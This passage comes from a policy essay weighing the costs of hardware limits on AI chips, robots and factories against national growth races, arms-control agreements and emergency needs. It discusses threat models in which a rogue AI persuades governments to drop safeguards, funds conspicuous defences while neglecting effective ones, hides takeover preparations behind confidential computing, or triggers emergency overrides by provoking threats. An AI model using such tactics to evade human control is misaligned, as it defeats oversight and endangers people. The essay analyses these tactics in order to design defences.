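| 3% | 12.4 months | 29 times | 90% |
| 10% | 13.2 months | 23 times | 73% |
| 25% | 15 months | 16 times | 50% |

This table assumes that every machine bears the extra cost. If a limit added 25% to the cost of only a tenth of the capital, the overall cost would rise by 2.5%, and the country would be 92% as large as its rival after five years. Choosing what to restrict therefore matters about as much as making the limits cheap.

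A country that starts ahead can afford more. If it starts *L* times as large as its rival, the rival catches up after

$$t = \frac{\log_2 L}{\frac{1}{D}-\frac{1}{D'}}$$

years. With yearly doubling, a six-month lead makes a country about 1.4 times as large. If limits slowed its doubling to 15 months, that lead would last two and a half years. If they added only 3% to the cost of capital, it would last about 17 years. A country that started only 10% larger would lose its lead in about eight months at the 15-month rate. Faster explosions leave less room for any penalty: with doubling times of 2 and 2.5 months, the slower country would fall from equality to half its rival's size in ten months.

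The leader also needs to be ahead in the kind of capital it restricts. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced AI chips, but the German research institute MERICS reports that China's large and varied manufacturing base gives it an advantage in industrial robotics. The United States could therefore accept limits on chips more easily than limits on robots.

Trade could help the country that accepts limits. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that if larger economies grow faster, a country's growth depends on the size of its trading bloc. The United States has about 25% of world output, so the countries with the other 75% could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A large bloc that required all its members to accept the same limits could likewise stay ahead of a smaller one that refused them. A commenter on the LessWrong version disagreed,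 arguing that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a large enough head start in AI and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Growth isn't worth much to people if a rogue AI takes the proceeds. Suppose limits leave a country with 90% of the output it would otherwise have, but cut the chance of losing everything from 20% to 10%. Its expected output is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, compared with 80% without the limits. Those figures are close, but they don't count the harm of people being killed, so the limits are the better choice for anyone who considers death worse than being 10% poorer.

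### Kokotajlo's argument that a state would refuse

In the LessWrong discussion of Buterin's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that the United States could prepare its industry and army for betrayal by every AI from OpenBrain, the leading company in AI 2027. But he predicted that it wouldn't, for three reasons. The precautions would slow the country down in its race with China. The government would already have decided in late 2027 that the AIs were trustworthy, and would have seen only supporting evidence since. And the AIs would be superhuman at politics and persuasion, so they would steer policy in their favor.

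Better engineering can do more about rivalry with China than about the other reasons for skipping safeguards, because it can lower their cost. Rivalry is a serious objection to anything that adds 25% to the cost of all capital, but a much weaker one to a chip feature that costs 1%. Lower costs don't correct misplaced trust, however. A government that is sure of its AI will see even a 1% cost as waste, and it will become more sure with each year that the AI works well.

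Persuasion is even harder to counter, because the AI would hardly need to lie. It could point out a limit's real drawbacks and offer to design a better one. Kokotajlo expects it to fund conspicuous defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. He compares this with OpenAI. He says the company could do much more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power in its own hands, and that its failure to do so doesn't convince most people it is malicious.

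Tom Davidson proposed testing an AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defences and separately asking human experts for theirs. If the AI missed a very good idea, that would be some evidence against it, and employees could train it not to hold back. Davidson admitted that a company probably wouldn't go to so much trouble. Finnveden thought the pressure could have a substantial effect if the whole company was behind it, and Kokotajlo conceded that this differed from the situation he had imagined, in which a few junior employees are suspicious and their leaders aren't.

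Two of Kokotajlo's reasons depend on timing. If governments adopted limits before they trusted AI with their economies, and before AI could out-argue their officials, cost would be the main obstacle. A limit built into a chip's circuits would then last as long as the chip, even if governments changed their minds. But governments would have to act while the danger still looked remote, when even a small cost is hard to justify.

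### Buyers who want security anyway

Some customers already pay for chip security. Confidential computing appeals to companies that don't want a cloud provider to read their data, and AI developers want to stop thieves from copying their models. Petrie and colleagues describe how this demand could lead to stronger controls. Companies would first combine existing features with locks, seals and cameras. Once a design was proven, governments could require it for their own secure data centres, or let companies that used it sell chips to more countries. States that later wanted an agreement would have working equipment to start from.

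These customers are mostly paying for secrecy, though. Confidential computing prevents the operator of a data centre from reading or altering a customer's work, so it could also hide a rogue AI's preparations for a takeover. Commercial products may also be less secure than they look. Aarne and Petrie point out that chipmakers hurry to release new products and that buyers are poorly equipped to judge their security. Customers might therefore pay for the tamper-resistant parts, but somebody else would have to insist on expiring licences.

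### A standard that every chip shares

An AI company that was alone in accepting limits would fall behind. With a 13% slowdown, a 100-day training run would take about two weeks longer. That is much shorter than the delay of more than three months that Kokotajlo expects from making an AI trustworthy, but a company in a close race might refuse both. If every advanced chip had the same limits, no company would gain on another by refusing them. The few companies that supply the chips could make this happen.

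Somebody still has to develop the standard. IFP, an American think tank, wants the government and industry to form a consortium that would build prototypes, test equipment and a fully verifiable data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with an interim standard based on existing products and then either reviewing those designs in detail or developing a new one internationally. They would also have inspectors test about one finished device in every thousand. If a factory slipped 1,000 compromised devices into its output, the chance that at least one would end up in the sample is

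$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Even if testing destroyed every sampled device, it would use up only 0.1% of production, plus the cost of the tests.

A bad standard would spread its faults just as widely. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location checks could make American chips less secure. That is a reason to let outsiders attack a design before it becomes compulsory. A standard also can't bind a state with its own chip plants. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a state could go back to making unrestricted chips.

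### Agreements between rivals

Rival states could agree to accept the same costs if each could check on the other. Petrie and colleagues summarise a model of when two powers would keep such an agreement. In a stripped-down version, keeping it is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth *w*, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If *c* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the cheater's chance of winning otherwise, cheating doesn't pay as long as

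$$(1-c)\,p\,w < 1.$$

With a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 75% chance of winning and a victory worth 1.5, the left side is about 1.01, so the choice is nearly even. Petrie and colleagues give roughly these values as the limits of a stable agreement. If inspectors caught cheating early enough to cut the cheater's chance of winning to 50%, the left side would fall to about 0.68. Fast detection therefore makes cheating less attractive, in addition to protecting the factories.

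An agreement could also reduce the growth penalty. The plan in *AI 2040* caps economic growth at one doubling a year. An economy that could otherwise double every nine months could use capital that cost a third more and still grow as fast as the cap allowed. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and equipment to verify how it is used might add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

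Robots would be harder to include. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify rules for data centres within a few years. It expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A general-purpose robot that could work in a warehouse or an army would raise some of the same difficulties.

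Supporters admit that these agreements would require sacrifices and are unlikely to happen. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) grants that its plan would give up America's technological lead, risk leaking sensitive information, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The interview with Kokotajlo gives *AI 2040*'s plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports a range of 3 to 15% from the plan's individual authors, and a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. That seems right, and it makes limits that a country could adopt alone without serious disadvantage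 more valuable.

### When people need to convert factories themselves

Industry that is hard to convert would also hinder its owners in an emergency. Carmakers could switch to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, and to ventilators in 2020, because their plants weren't limited to making cars. The local defences that Vitalik Buterin favours would need huge numbers of lamps, air filters and tests, perhaps at short notice. People who discovered a rogue AI might also have to convert factories to fight it.

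Suppose an emergency requires converting a particular plant once in 50 years, and a limit delays the conversion by four months. The delay would take up less than 1% of the 50 years, but it would come when the plant's output mattered most.

The best limits would delay a rogue AI much more than they delayed people. Removing a robot's joints or a plant's spare tools slows both equally. A rogue AI might need months to get around a local key if it had to deceive or replace the people who held it, but the plant's managers could have those people turn it the same afternoon. For plants that a country might need in a war or pandemic, limits on permission therefore look better than permanent changes to the machines.

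Such limits need an emergency override, which a rogue AI might try to trigger by exaggerating a threat or provoking a real one. An override could expire after a few weeks, cover only named products, and require officials to confirm the emergency by a route the AI doesn't control. An order for ventilators could need fewer signatures than an order for drones. These safeguards would be weak in a major war, when a government that was losing would probably lift every limit. A country could prepare for that by keeping some flexible plants under close human control and storing tools for the rest, though it would have to pay for idle equipment.

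### Where limits would cost least

Chips in large data centres are the best place to start, because they are easy to convert and the change would probably slow customers down only slightly. Phones and home computers could stay unrestricted. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate from *AI 2040*'s plan that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly. A rogue AI could still run smaller models on some of these devices.

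Local approval for machine tools should also take little time. If a machine shop changed products ten times a year and each approval took an hour, it would lose 10 of perhaps 6,000 working hours, or under 0.2%. A shop that made a new part every hour would need people to approve its designs in batches. Local approval of software updates for robot fleets should take similarly little time.

Humanoids are harder to restrict without making them less useful, because buyers pay for the same flexibility that makes them dangerous. Weakening their bodies would destroy much of their value. Expiring permissions would preserve it, but people would have to visit more often to renew them. Tight limits on mass-production lines would cost little but add little, since those lines are already hard to convert. Moving existing plants apart looks like the worst value for money, because it could add a third or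 more to the cost of a plant and the same AI might still control both halves.
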